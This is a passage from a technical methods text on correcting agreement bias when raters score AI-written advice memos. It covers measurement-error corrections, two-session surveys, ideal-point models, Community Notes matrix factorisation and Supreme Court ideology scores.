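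That small variance makes the agreement effect harder to estimate precisely. With 1,000 ratings per memo, its standard error is about 0.19 points with district averages, compared with 0.06 if the evaluator knows every prior. The corrected lead of memo X is less affected, with a standard error of 0.08 instead of 0.06. If support were instead 68% in the centre and 62% in the suburbs, the standard error of the agreement effect would be nearly a full point, which would make the estimate useless.

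Predictions from a statistical model can work like group averages. Hyslop and Imbens (2001), in *Bias from Classical and Other Forms of Measurement Error*, show that a predictor causes no bias if its values are the best possible predictions from some set of information. The predictions have to be well calibrated, meaning that 80% of the raters assigned 0.8 are supporters. If a model assigned 0.95 in the centre and 0.35 in the suburbs when the true shares were 0.8 and 0.5, the estimated agreement effect would be only half a point. Averages based on a handful of people also add classical error.

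Boe, Shaw and colleagues (2022), in *Issues in Implementing Regression Calibration Analyses*, give two further conditions for Berkson error to be harmless. The error must not help predict the rating once the true prior is known, and it must be unrelated to the other variables in the regression, here the memo or adviser that the rater was given. Random assignment of memos ensures the second condition when the advice is fixed in advance. The result is exact only in a linear model such as the one used here. If raters just approve or disapprove and the evaluator fits a logistic regression, a common model for yes-or-no outcomes, the result holds only approximately.

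### Errors related to the rating

Classical error can shrink an agreement effect but cannot create one. *Differential* error, which is related to the rating, can make an effect appear where none exists. For example, an evaluator might infer whether raters agreed with a memo from the tone of their comments on it. Lenient raters give high ratings and kind comments to everything, so the evaluator would count too many of them as agreeing.

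Suppose half the raters are lenient and score every memo 0.5 points above the average, while the rest are strict and score it 0.5 points below. The measure overstates lenient raters' agreement by 0.2 and understates strict raters' agreement by 0.2, and its overall reliability is still 0.6. The covariance between these errors and the ratings is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The errors therefore raise the estimated agreement effect by 0.26 points, which is this covariance divided by the variance of the measured agreement scores, 0.38.

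If agreement has no real effect, the evaluator will still estimate an effect of 0.26 points and wrongly put memo Y ahead by 0.08. If the real effect is 1 point, the estimate is 0.86, which is closer to the truth than the 0.6 from purely random noise, but only because the two errors happen to offset each other. If the measure had counted strict raters as agreeing, the estimate would have been 0.34.

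Xin and colleagues found errors of this kind in data on car insurance in North Carolina. They compared premiums by race using both self-reported race and race inferred from names and addresses. The errors in inferred race varied with the racial make-up and economic conditions of the postal area, and were still related to premiums after the usual controls. As a result, using inferred race could understate or overstate racial disparities in premiums.

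A measure taken before the rater sees the memo is much safer than one that depends on their reaction to it, even if both pick up leniency. Suppose lenient raters look more supportive of the charge than they are, because they wrote warmly about everything in the past. This inflates the agreement effect by 0.26 points among readers of memo X and reduces it by the same amount among readers of memo Y. The two errors cancel if each memo has the same number of readers. If the measure depends on the reaction to the memo, leniency looks like agreement with whichever memo the rater read, so the errors do not cancel.

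Evaluators cannot detect differential error from the ratings and scores alone. Carroll and Ruppert point out that checking for it requires knowing the true values for some people.

### Tailored advice

Random assignment does not keep the comparison fair when an adviser tailors its recommendation to the rater. Take a panel split evenly between supporters and opponents, and two advisers whose memos are equally good. One sends everyone the same memo. Half of its readers agree with it, so its average rating is 4.5. The other sends each rater the memo they already agree with, so its average is 5.0.

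An evaluator who assigns every rater the panel average of 0.5 cannot detect this. Measured agreement is 0.5 for a rater who received memo X and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for a rater who received memo Y. Both advisers therefore seem to get equal agreement, and the correction leaves the whole false lead of 0.5 points in place. Even an evaluator who knew from an earlier study that the agreement effect is exactly 1 point would subtract half a point from both advisers.

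The assigned value understates agreement by 0.5 for readers of tailored advice and is right on average for the rest, so its error is not unrelated to the other variables in the regression, as the method requires. Hyslop and Imbens describe how predicted values that cause no bias when used as a predictor can bias estimates towards zero when used as the outcome. Here agreement is the outcome, and the estimated difference between the two advisers shrinks from 0.5 to zero.

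Finer groups help only partly. If half the panel lives in districts with 80% support and half in districts with 20%, measured agreement with tailored advice averages 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Even with the correct agreement effect of 1 point, the correction removes 0.18 of the 0.50 and leaves 0.32. It removes 36% because districts account for 36% of the variation in priors.

A noisy score for each individual does better. Its errors average out, so measured agreement with the tailored advice averages 1, the correct value. Everyone who received tailored advice agrees with it, so the evaluator has to estimate the agreement effect from the fixed advice. At a reliability of 0.6, this estimate would remove 0.30 of the 0.50, and correcting for the noise could remove the rest. The individual score loses this advantage if the adviser used the same noisy record as the evaluator, because a rater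 whose beliefs were recorded wrongly would get the wrong memo and still count as agreeing.

The effect of an error in the measured prior depends on whether the adviser knows more about the raters than the evaluator does. If the adviser knew only their districts and sent X to the supportive ones and Y to the others, 80% of readers would agree, and district averages would show that. When the adviser knows more, the evaluator must follow Boe and colleagues' rule that the model predicting a missing value include the same other variables as the final regression. The evaluator would then have to predict agreement separately for each adviser, which requires asking some of the raters for their own priors. In their study of potassium and high blood pressure, using a variable for the prediction but omitting it from the final regression moved the odds ratio from 0.76 to 0.90 and made a significant result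 insignificant.

### Correcting for a known reliability

If the error is classical and the evaluator knows the reliability, the simplest fix is to divide the estimated agreement effect by the reliability. In the running example, this gives 0.6 / 0.6 = 1, and the correction removes the full 0.30 points. With Berkson error, the estimate is already right, so dividing would be a mistake.

Dividing to correct an estimate increases its uncertainty as well as its size. Nab and Groenwold (2021), in *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*, show this with blood pressure and kidney function in pregnant women. A single blood-pressure reading had a reliability of 0.6. Before correction, a 10 mmHg increase in blood pressure was associated with a 1.18-unit rise in creatinine, a marker of kidney function, with a 95% confidence interval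 of 0.14 to 2.23. After correction, the estimate was 2.04, with an interval of 0.22 to 4.23, nearly twice as wide.

The loss of precision is much smaller for a comparison of memos X and Y, because the evaluator multiplies the agreement effect by only 0.30. With 1,000 ratings per memo, the standard error of the agreement effect is about 0.08 after division, compared with 0.06 when priors are known exactly. The standard error of the corrected lead stays at about 0.06, so removing a bias of 0.12 is clearly worth the small loss of precision.

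An approximate reliability is good enough in this example. If the true value is 0.6, dividing by any assumed value between 0.43 and 1 gives a smaller error than not dividing. Assuming 0.5 removes 0.36 points and puts memo Y ahead by 0.06, while assuming 0.7 leaves memo X ahead by 0.04.

When a measure is very unreliable, an error in the estimated noise variance changes the corrected result more. Carroll and Ruppert describe a study of saturated fat and breast cancer in which more than three quarters of the variation in reported fat intake seemed to be noise. The correction changed the estimate from −0.97 to −4.67, with an interval from −10.37 to −1.38. The calculation divides by the total variance (0.217) minus the noise variance (0.171). If the noise variance had been 0.19, the estimate would have been about −7.8.

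*Simulation-extrapolation* (SIMEX) is an alternative when the model is too complicated for simple division. The analyst adds extra noise to the scores, typically 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 times the original noise variance, and repeats the analysis about 100 times at each level. In the running example, the average estimated agreement effect would fall from 0.60 to 0.50, 0.43, 0.38 and 0.33 as the noise increases. The analyst then fits a curve through these points and extends it back to zero noise. A quadratic curve gives 0.85 here, so the correction would leave about 0.05 of the 0.30-point gap.

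Nab and Groenwold found the same shortfall across their simulations. SIMEX had a median bias of −19%, and its 95% intervals contained the true value 85% of the time in the median case. Regression calibration, which amounts to division in a linear model, had a median bias of 0.8%, and its intervals contained the true value 95% of the time. SIMEX estimates varied slightly less, but division is the better choice for a linear rating model.

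Both methods need a reliability that fits the panel. Carroll and Ruppert warn against borrowing one from another study, because reliability depends on how much people's true values differ as well as on the noise. In the running example, the score's reliability of 0.6 would drop to 0.37 in a panel where 90% support the charge. Reliability also falls when the regression includes other variables that predict agreement. If whether the memo fits the rater's party line explained half the variation in agreement, the reliability would drop from 0.6 to 0.43.

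Evaluators can estimate reliability by measuring the same raters twice, for instance by scoring separate halves of each person's record. If the errors in the two scores are unrelated and equally large, a correlation of 0.43 between the scores implies a reliability of 0.6 for the full record. Canen and Enamorado (2026), in *When Predictions Become Regressors*, use split data more directly, using each measure to filter the noise out of the other. They reanalysed a study of more than half a million speeches in the German parliament, which had found that speeches in language more typical of women drew fewer reactions. The estimated effect grew by 50 to 100% for most outcomes. Their method fails if the two measures share an error, as they would if a rater's whole record came from an unusual period.

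Political scientists often standardise estimates of ideology to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Jerzak and Jessee (2025), in *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors*, show that the estimated effect then shrinks only by the square root of the reliability. With a reliability of 0.6, the estimate is 0.77 of the true effect instead of 0.6, so dividing by 0.6 would overstate the effect of a one-standard-deviation difference in priors by 29%. Setting the mean to 0 is a bigger problem for comparing memos, because it removes the information that most of the panel supports the charge. If the evaluator uses the score as agreement with memo X and its negative as agreement with memo Y, both averages are 0 and the correction removes nothing.

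Some analysts pull each score towards the panel average instead of dividing by the reliability afterwards. At a reliability of 0.6, a score of 1.4 becomes 0.65 + 0.6 × (1.4 − 0.65) = 1.1. This turns classical error into Berkson error and gives the same result as division if all scores are equally noisy. If they are not, the analyst pulls the noisier scores further, and Chen, Gu and Kwon (2025) show in *Empirical Bayes shrinkage (mostly) does not correct the measurement error in regression* that the result can be badly biased. It is correct only if the amount of pulling is unrelated to the outcome once the true value is fixed. This condition could easily fail for politically active raters, who tend to leave longer records, which need less pulling, and may also react more strongly to advice they dislike. Chen and colleagues recommend the classical correction, which subtracts the average noise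 variance from the variance of the scores and does not need this assumption.

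## Asking in a separate session

An evaluator can ask raters for their views on the congestion charge weeks before they rate, instead of just before. Because each rater answers directly, the evaluator doesn't need to estimate those views from a statistical model or a group average. But raters may change their minds before the second session, answer carelessly in the first, remember what they said, or never come back.

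### Running the two sessions

For memos X and Y, the procedure would look like this:

1. Recruit people through a service that gives each participant a permanent ID, so that the evaluator can link the two sessions.
2. Ask for their opinions on about 30 policies in random order. One question is whether the city should charge drivers to enter the centre at busy times, which is exactly what the memos disagree about. Ask how sure they are as well.
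3. Wait for some weeks.
4. Invite everyone who answered, whatever their view, to a study with a different title and layout. The invitation can truthfully describe it as rating written advice.
5. Assign each person a memo at random once they have opened the rating session, and collect the rating before asking anything about the charge.

The other 29 questions keep the charge from standing out, so people have less reason to dwell on it or guess what the evaluator is interested in. They also let the evaluator reuse the panel for memos on other policies. The consent form can say that researchers may link answers across studies, and the evaluator can explain the connection afterwards.

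An evaluator who knows the priors in advance can also invite equal numbers of supporters and opponents. In an evenly split panel, the false gap between two equally good memos is zero even without a correction. But if one person in ten ticks the wrong side in the first session, a panel that looks evenly split will contain about 56% supporters, and 0.11 points of the original 0.30-point false gap will remain. Balancing also does not correct for advice tailored to agree with each rater.

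### Choosing the interval

Jordan and colleagues found that adding up to 20 short survey items between two questions did not reduce the distortion, so the gap has to be much longer than a single session. The length needed depends partly on how long people remember their answers. *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys* (Rettig and Struminskaya, 2023) cites a 1990 experiment in which about 70% of people correctly repeated an answer after 9 minutes and about 40% after two weeks.

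Some of those people gave the same answer because they still held the same opinion or guessed correctly, not because they remembered it. To separate these cases, Rettig and Struminskaya first asked people whether they remembered their earlier answer, then asked them to repeat it. The share of correct repetitions among people who say they don't remember shows how often stable opinions and luck produce the same answer without memory. If people who say they do remember are correct more often, the difference is an estimate of the effect of memory.

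Rettig and Struminskaya applied this method to a German online panel whose members had answered two questions related to environmental awareness, on scales from 0 to 10. Four months later, some people still remembered their answers, but far fewer than in studies that repeated a question within one survey. The researchers conclude that memory is unlikely to cause much measurement error after four months or longer.

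That may be slightly too optimistic for ratings. People who could not recall their exact answer were most often off by only one point, so many would still have known which side they had taken, which is enough to make someone feel committed to it. People were also more likely to remember extreme answers. If opponents of the charge feel more strongly than supporters, more of them will remember their answers, and a difference in how the two groups react can bias the comparison of memos.

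On the other hand, a rating session gives people little reason to think back to their earlier answers. In memory studies, participants see the old question and are asked to recall their answer, whereas a rater sees only a memo, in what looks like an unrelated study. Many online participants also take a lot of surveys. Jordan and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a paid research panel, and the median participant had taken dozens of surveys in the previous month. Rettig and Struminskaya found no link between panel experience and memory, however, so taking many surveys may not make people forget any single one faster.

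A long interval gives opinions time to change. Individual changes in both directions mostly add noise, but an event that shifts opinion across the whole city is a bigger problem. Suppose support for the charge falls from 65% to 60% between the sessions. On the day of the rating, the false gap between the memos is 1 × (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.20 points. An evaluator who knows the agreement effect but relies on the 65% figure will subtract 0.30 and put memo Y ahead by 0.10. To check for such a shift, the evaluator can poll a new group, who will not rate anything, in the week of the rating.

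One to two months seems a sensible interval for most policy questions. After two weeks, many people can still repeat their earlier answers, while a four-month gap leaves more time for events to change their views. If a vote or a launch date is approaching, the evaluator should finish both sessions before it.

### How stable policy opinions are

Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan, in *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability*, measured stability over a similar interval. They analysed a survey that asked Americans the same 13 policy questions in early January and late February 2014. A single ideological dimension, meaning whatever a person's views on the other issues could predict, accounted for 14% of the variation in answers. Stable opinions specific to one issue accounted for 42%. The remaining 45% was instability, with people giving different answers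 on the two occasions. (The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.)

A single answer has a reliability of about 0.55. With only two surveys, Lauderdale and colleagues could not tell how much of the instability was carelessness and how much was real change. They found very little sign of people moving left or right across many issues at once, which suggests that much of the instability was noise. If so, it would also appear after a few days, and answers would be only slightly less stable after two months than after two weeks.

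Agreement depends only on which side a person takes, and sides are somewhat more stable than exact positions. When Lauderdale and colleagues reduced the answers to three categories, one for the status quo and one for each direction of change, ideology's share rose to 20% and instability fell by the same amount. That puts reliability at about 0.6, the value used in the running example.

Stability also varies between issues and between people. Answers on immigration, marijuana, gay rights and health care were the most stable, and answers on labour unions were the least stable. Instability made up 38% of the variation among people with above-average political knowledge and 51% among the rest. Lauderdale and colleagues would expect more instability on less prominent issues, which probably include a congestion charge in a city that has never debated one.

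Evaluators can measure the reliability they need by having some people from the first session answer the question about the charge again while the others rate memos. They then divide the estimated agreement effect by the correlation between this group's two answers. These answers are as far apart in time as the other people's answers and ratings. The correction works whether people answered carelessly or changed their minds, as long as overall support stayed the same. If some people repeat their first answer from memory, the correlation will be too high and the correction too small.

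This also works for yes-or-no answers, even though their errors aren't classical. Suppose one person in ten ticks the wrong side in each session. The correlation between the sessions is then 0.62, and the raw estimate of the agreement effect is 0.77 points. Dividing the estimate by the correlation gives 1.25, which is too high. But the wrong ticks also shrink the difference in measured agreement between the memos, from 0.30 to 0.24. The correction is 1.25 × 0.24 = 0.30 points, which is equal to the false gap. The method works as long as mistakes are equally common in both camps.

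### Averaging several questions

Asking more than one question reduces the noise. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, argued that opinions look unstable largely because single survey questions measure them badly, and that averaging several questions reveals stable views across most of the public. The standard formula for the gain is

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

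where k is the number of questions and r is the reliability of each. If r is 0.55, two questions give a reliability of 0.71, three give 0.79 and five give 0.86. With three questions and no further correction, about 0.06 points of the false gap would remain, compared with nearly 0.14 for one question.

The formula assumes that all the questions measure the same opinion and that their errors are unrelated. Someone in a bad mood may answer every question about traffic more negatively, so the gain within one session will be smaller than these figures.

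What the evaluator averages also matters. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2018) note that the stability Ansolabehere and colleagues found applies at least to broad "issue domains". A person can have a stable view of government spending in general but not of one particular programme.

Lauderdale and colleagues estimate how answers split between ideology, opinion specific to the issue, and instability. If an evaluator averages answers on 13 different issues, each with the average split, the result is 83% stable because most of the noise cancels out. But opinions specific to each issue cancel out too, so the average would account for only about 17% of the variation in people's stable opinions on a fourteenth issue. One question about that issue would account for about 55%.

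The evaluator should therefore ask two or three differently worded questions about the charge itself. Questions on parking fees or bus lanes are less useful, though probably better than questions on unrelated policies. Each extra question makes the topic more noticeable, but two or three scattered among 30 others should not attract much attention.

### Lasting effects of the first survey

The first survey may still affect people when they return, even if they have forgotten their answers. Survey researchers call this *panel conditioning*. A question about a congestion charge could lead someone to read about the subject or form an opinion. Their first answer would then be out of date, and their rating would not be quite the one they would have given if they hadn't taken the first survey.

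There is less evidence on practice effects, the effects of having done a task before, than on memory. Rettig and Struminskaya cite research in which practice effects lasted 12 to 16 weeks. But rating a memo is a different task from answering an opinion question, so practice probably matters less here. Experience with surveys does not seem to protect much against the distortion caused by asking for an opinion beforehand. Jordan and colleagues found that this distortion was about equal among people who take many surveys and people who take few.

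An evaluator can test for conditioning by leaving the questions about the charge out of a random half of the first surveys. The two halves are otherwise treated the same, so any systematic difference in their later ratings comes from those questions. As in the four-group test for reactivity, overall averages would hardly show a change in the agreement effect, so it helps to compare the two halves within a group that is likely to lean one way, such as people who said in the first survey that they drive to work.

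### Dropout between the sessions

Lauderdale and colleagues analysed a January 2014 survey of 1,137 people, only 513 of whom (45%) also took the February survey. At that return rate, an evaluator who wants 1,000 ratings of each of two memos, with each person rating one, needs more than 4,400 people in the first session.

The cost of a separate session depends on the length of the survey. Rahman and colleagues paid $1,973, including platform fees, for 650 responses to a survey with a median completion time of 9.5 minutes. At that rate, about $3 per person, surveying 4,400 people would cost roughly $13,500 before anyone rated a memo.

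People who return also differ from those who drop out. In the 2014 survey, returners scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on political knowledge. The difference is modest, but more knowledgeable people give more stable answers, so an evaluator should estimate reliability from the people who returned.

Dropout before the rating session does not bias the comparison of memos if the evaluator assigns the memos after people return. X and Y then go to similar groups, even if supporters of the charge are more likely to come back. The evaluator also knows the earlier answers of everyone who dropped out, and can weight those who return to match the original panel. Dropout after people see the memo is more serious. If opponents of the charge close the page when they see memo X, its remaining readers will be unusually favourable to it.

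### Screening by general belief

Rahman and colleagues used a separate survey to select judges for their study of AI debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a claim and a person decides which side is right. They recruited through Prolific, which already had participants' answers on whether they were for or against COVID-19 vaccines. The 650 people who took the survey answered questions about their background, their political views and the pandemic.

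From these, the researchers shortlisted 158 people whose answers were clear and consistent, keeping demographic groups balanced. Further checks on completion time and thoroughness left 68, half of them sceptics. The researchers defined sceptics as people who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

GPT-4o then matched claims to the survey questions, so each judge received up to 15 claims on subjects the survey had covered. Before each debate, the judge still had to say whether the claim was true and how confident they were. Rahman and colleagues needed this verdict to measure how the debate changed people's minds, but it meant asking judges directly about their beliefs. Judges changed their verdict in 24% to 28% of the debate sessions, so stating one did not commit them to it completely. Every judge had to state a verdict, so the study cannot compare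 them with judges who were not asked first.

Mainstream judges and sceptics were almost equally accurate in their initial verdicts in the debate sessions (64.2% and 62.0%), so it is tempting to conclude that they judged the claims in much the same way. But these figures are averages over many claims, and differences on individual claims can cancel out. The following numbers are invented, but the claims are two of those in the study:

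| | Cloth masks are less effective than surgical masks (true) | Hydroxychloroquine is consistently effective (false) | Average correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges | 40% | 88% | 64% |
| Sceptics | 86% | 38% | 62% |

Here, people who trust masks tend to reject a true claim that some masks offer weak protection, while sceptics accept it. The mainstream judges do better on hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that some people promoted as a COVID-19 treatment. The two groups' average accuracy is almost equal, but a judge's group predicts their verdict on each claim well.

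The real averages rule out complete disagreement, since both groups were right more than half the time. But they could have given opposite verdicts on as many as 74% of the claims, or agreed on almost all of them. To find out which is closer to the truth, someone would have to compare the verdicts claim by claim.

### General and specific questions compared

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) measured this link directly in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They analysed responses from 507 human judges on 10 scientific or technological topics, each with 10 subtopics. The judges first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have or have not developed aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In the supersonic example, one statement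 was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market, and the other was that it had only funded exploratory research and then lost interest. After answering, the judges read a debate or questioned a single AI adviser.

The researchers wrote the statements so that a person's general belief should favour one of the specific statements. For example, someone who thinks reliable supersonic aircraft have never existed has good reason to doubt that the United States banned them from carrying passengers. But the two beliefs matched in only 67.34% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing. Among judges who later read a debate about the same subtopic, 61.7% of those with the correct general belief also chose the correct specific statement, compared with 20.0% of those with the wrong one. Across all the experiments, the figures were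 about 65% and 30%.

If views on a congestion charge followed the same pattern, an evaluator who used a general belief as the prior would estimate an agreement effect of only 0.65 − 0.30 = 0.35 points instead of 1. With a calibration sample, a group who answer both the general and the specific question, the evaluator could assign priors of 0.65 and 0.30 instead of 1 and 0. The estimate would then be right on average for memos X and Y, although less precise. With tailored advice, this correction would remove only about 0.06 points of a false lead of 0.50, because the general belief accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the specific one.

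The match could be better or worse for policy opinions. Carro and colleagues deliberately chose unfamiliar topics, and average confidence before the debate was only 53 to 63 out of 100, depending on the experiment. People with firmer opinions might be more consistent. But participants answered the general question just before the specific one, which may have encouraged matching answers. The match would probably be weaker with weeks between the two questions.

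Both studies asked for the specific belief immediately before the debate, when asking could affect the judgement. An evaluator who knows the memo topics in advance can ask in the first session instead, at no extra cost. Rahman and colleagues used a screening survey that already contained some quite specific questions, including whether hydroxychloroquine works. For a claim about that drug, a judge's answer would probably measure the prior better than their classification as mainstream or sceptical.

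## Inferring priors from past votes and ratings

Asking raters about their priors in a separate session takes weeks, and many participants never return for the second part. But some raters have already recorded their opinions, such as in votes in a city's online polls or ratings of earlier advice, and a statistical model can estimate their priors from these records. This takes none of the raters' time and doesn't remind them of their views before they rate. The main difficulty is that past ratings contain the bias the evaluator wants to measure.

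### The ideal-point model

Political scientists use *ideal-point models*, which they adapted from educational testing, to place legislators and judges on a line according to how they vote. Each person has a position on the line. Each item has a *cut-point*, the position at which a person is equally likely to vote yes or no, and a *slope*, which measures how sharply the item divides people on either side of the cut-point. The model is

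chance of a yes vote = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (position − cut-point)))

With a slope of 1, a person one unit above the cut-point has a 73% chance of voting yes, and a person one unit below it has a 27% chance. In an example from *Practical Issues in Implementing and Understanding Bayesian Ideal Point Estimation*, a person is 2.4 units above the cut-point, which gives a 92% chance.

The slope can also be negative, so researchers don't have to decide in advance which side a yes vote favours, but they must work out afterwards what the line represents. It is often left against right, but *Measuring Political Preferences* (Epstein, Martin and Quinn, 2023) cites a study of Norway's Supreme Court in which the judges divided over how far to defer to the government.

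For example, suppose raters are at −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and every item has a cut-point of 0 and a slope of 1. After a yes vote, the probability of each position is its starting probability (one third) multiplied by the chance of a yes vote from that position, rescaled so that the three results add up to 1.

| Position | Chance of a yes vote | Probability after one yes | Probability after four yes votes |
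|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.81 |

The estimated position is the average of the three positions, weighted by these probabilities. After one yes vote, the estimate is 0.31 with a standard deviation of 0.76, only slightly below the 0.82 before any vote. After four yes votes, the estimate is 0.79 with a standard deviation of 0.44. Averaged over every possible voting record, one vote accounts for 14% of the variation in positions, four votes for 40% and eight for 59%.

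To turn a rater's position into a prior, the evaluator also needs the congestion charge's cut-point and slope, which can only come from people with both a voting record and a known view of the charge. If the charge also has a cut-point of 0 and a slope of 1, a rater with four yes votes has a 68% chance of supporting it. The evaluator should enter 0.68 as that rater's prior instead of counting them as a supporter. If the model is right, the remaining error is Berkson error, which does no harm when everyone gets the same advice.

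### The factorisation behind Community Notes

The social network X, formerly Twitter, applies a similar model to ratings. In its Community Notes programme, volunteers write short notes that correct misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X wants to publish notes that appeal to people who usually disagree, but it has never asked the raters for their politics. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, which was the programme's original name, solve this with a *matrix factorisation*:

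predicted rating = constant + rater leniency + note quality + rater factor × note factor

The two factors can each be positive or negative. If a rater's factor is 0.8, a note with a factor of 0.5 gains 0.4 from that rater and a note with a factor of −0.5 loses 0.4. The product of the two factors therefore has the same function as the rating model's agreement effect multiplied by agreement.

A computer finds all these numbers from the ratings alone, adjusting the numbers until the predicted ratings are close to the actual ones. It also penalises large values, five times as heavily for leniency and quality as for the factors, so it explains ratings by viewpoint as far as possible before raising a note's quality score. A note needs a quality score of at least 0.40 to be published.

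Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, tested an early version in a survey of 7,387 users. People who saw notes chosen by factorisation were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by a simple supermajority vote. Democrats also found the factorisation's notes about 3 percentage points more helpful than the comparison notes, and Republicans about 10 points. This suggests that allowing for viewpoint improves the selection of notes, though the survey didn't test whether the factors match anyone's beliefs. But in later simulations by Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), reported in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, the algorithm suppressed a substantial share of the helpful notes and was highly sensitive to rater bias.

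The core of the algorithm has changed little. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that X now refits it every hour to about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters, and that a note's factor must also be between −0.5 and 0.5. Since late 2025, a second model has allowed X to publish notes with fewer ratings. Outside developers' AI systems have also written notes since July 2025, and people rate these the same way as human notes.

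Laprevotte calculates that the penalty on quality has the same effect as adding about nine ratings of zero helpfulness to every note. A note with nine real ratings therefore gets half the score it would get without the penalty. Memos with 1,000 ratings would lose less than 1%.

A more serious problem for comparing memos is that the ratings do not determine which rater has a factor of zero. Adding the same amount to every rater's factor, and subtracting that amount times the note factor from each note's quality, leaves every prediction unchanged. In the running example, suppose supporters of the charge have a factor of 0.5 and opponents −0.5. Memo X then has a factor of 1 and memo Y a factor of −1, and both correctly have a quality of 4.5. But if zero is set at the average of a panel with 65% supporters, supporters have a factor of 0.35 and opponents −0.65. The same ratings then give X a quality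 of 4.65 and Y a quality of 4.35, which restores the full false gap of 0.30.

In Community Notes, the penalties determine where zero falls on the rater-factor scale. The penalty on rater factors pulls zero towards the average rater, while the penalty on quality pulls it towards a point where notes from both sides have about the same estimated quality. An evaluator whose panel leans heavily to one side should instead set zero midway between known supporters and known opponents.

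### What the rater factor captures

In the United States, the factors closely follow party politics. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) refitted the model to 133 million ratings. 95.0% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress had a negative factor, and 94.6% of notes on posts by Democrats had a positive one. Raters' factors correlated at 0.74 with the political leaning of the news outlets they cited in their notes.

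In the 13 countries Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared, the factor followed each country's main political divide, which was not always purely left–right. In Japan and Brazil, it also reflected attitudes to elites and institutions.

Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, show that trust in institutions should have a separate factor. They compared models by their typical error in predicting ratings held back from the fitting. With ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, the error was 0.377 with no factors, 0.309 with one, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three. They interpret the first factor as left–right politics and the second as trust in institutions, based on the topics at each factor's extremes. All of X's own models still use a single factor.

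Neither factor is a prior about a specific question. A congestion charge may divide drivers from bus riders, and both groups may include people from both sides of national politics. If raters' factors were unrelated to their views on the charge, both memos would get a factor near zero and the entire 0.30-point gap would count as quality.

### Circularity

Ratings of earlier AI advice seem an ideal source of priors, because the evaluator already has them and they may cover similar questions. Suppose a rater has scored several memos for and against restrictions on cars. The evaluator subtracts the rater's average score for the memos against restrictions from the average for the memos in favor, which removes the effect of the rater's leniency, and treats a positive difference as support for restrictions.

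That difference measures how much the rater's opinions have affected past ratings, which may not match the opinions themselves. A supporter who judges memos impartially would give both groups the same average and look undecided. This matters little if the evaluator only wants to correct scores, because an impartial rater's scores need no correction. But the difference can't show whether an agreement effect exists, because raters who have favoured one side in the past will probably favour it again, whatever the reason, and the evaluator has no independent evidence that the reason is their prior.

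Differences in how sensitive raters are to quality can also be mistaken for differences in opinion. The Community Notes model assumes that a better note raises everyone's rating equally. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) propose adding a measure of each rater's sensitivity to quality, because the standard model gives all raters equal influence on the quality estimate once it has accounted for ideology. Suppose the earlier memos for restrictions were better written by one point on average. A discerning rater might score them 1.5 points higher than the others, and a careless rater 0.5 points higher. Compared with the average rater, the discerning one would look like a supporter of restrictions and the careless one like an opponent, even if neither had any opinion about cars. A correction based on these scores would remove part of a real difference in quality.

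### Martin–Quinn and Segal–Cover scores

Researchers who study the US Supreme Court have debated this problem for decades. Many believe justices vote according to their ideology, but the easiest way to learn a justice's ideology is from her votes. If researchers call a justice conservative because she casts conservative votes, they can say only that her "votes predict her votes", as Epstein and colleagues put it.

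Martin–Quinn scores are estimated from justices' votes, so using them to explain the same votes would be circular. *Dynamic Ideal Point Estimation* (Martin and Quinn, 2002) fitted an ideal-point model to the votes and let each justice's position change from one term to the next. Epstein and colleagues consider such scores precise and well suited to describing the Court, for example when studying whether justices drift left or right during their careers.

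In *Ideological Values and the Votes of U.S. Supreme Court Justices*, Segal and Cover (1989) measured justices' ideology using newspaper editorials published before the Senate confirmed each nominee. They scored each nominee from −1 (unanimously conservative) to 1 (unanimously liberal). Because nominees had not yet voted on the Court, their votes there could not affect these *Segal–Cover scores*.

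Segal, Epstein and colleagues (1995), in *Ideological Values and the Votes of U.S. Supreme Court Justices Revisited*, compared the scores with the percentage of cases in which each justice took the liberal side between 1946 and 1993.

| Justices appointed by | Correlation with civil liberties votes | Correlation with economic votes |
|---|---|---|
| Roosevelt and Truman | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Eisenhower to the elder Bush | 0.80 | 0.61 |

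For the later justices, the scores account for 64% of the variation in civil liberties voting and 37% in economic voting. That is impressive for a measure based on a few editorials, but it misses large differences between individuals. Warren Burger and Harry Blackmun both scored −0.77, yet Burger took the liberal side in 29.6% of civil liberties cases and Blackmun in 52.3%.

Segal and colleagues suggest two reasons for the weaker results among the earlier justices. Newspapers published fewer editorials about them, and those editorials mostly discussed economic policy. The second reason can explain poor predictions on civil liberties but not the even lower correlation on economic cases. Much of that low correlation comes from Robert Jackson, whose perfect liberal score rested largely on two editorial statements about his loyalty to the New Deal. Without him, the economic correlation rises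 from 0.31 to 0.57. So a score based on very little text can be badly wrong, and with only eleven justices, one such error can change the result.

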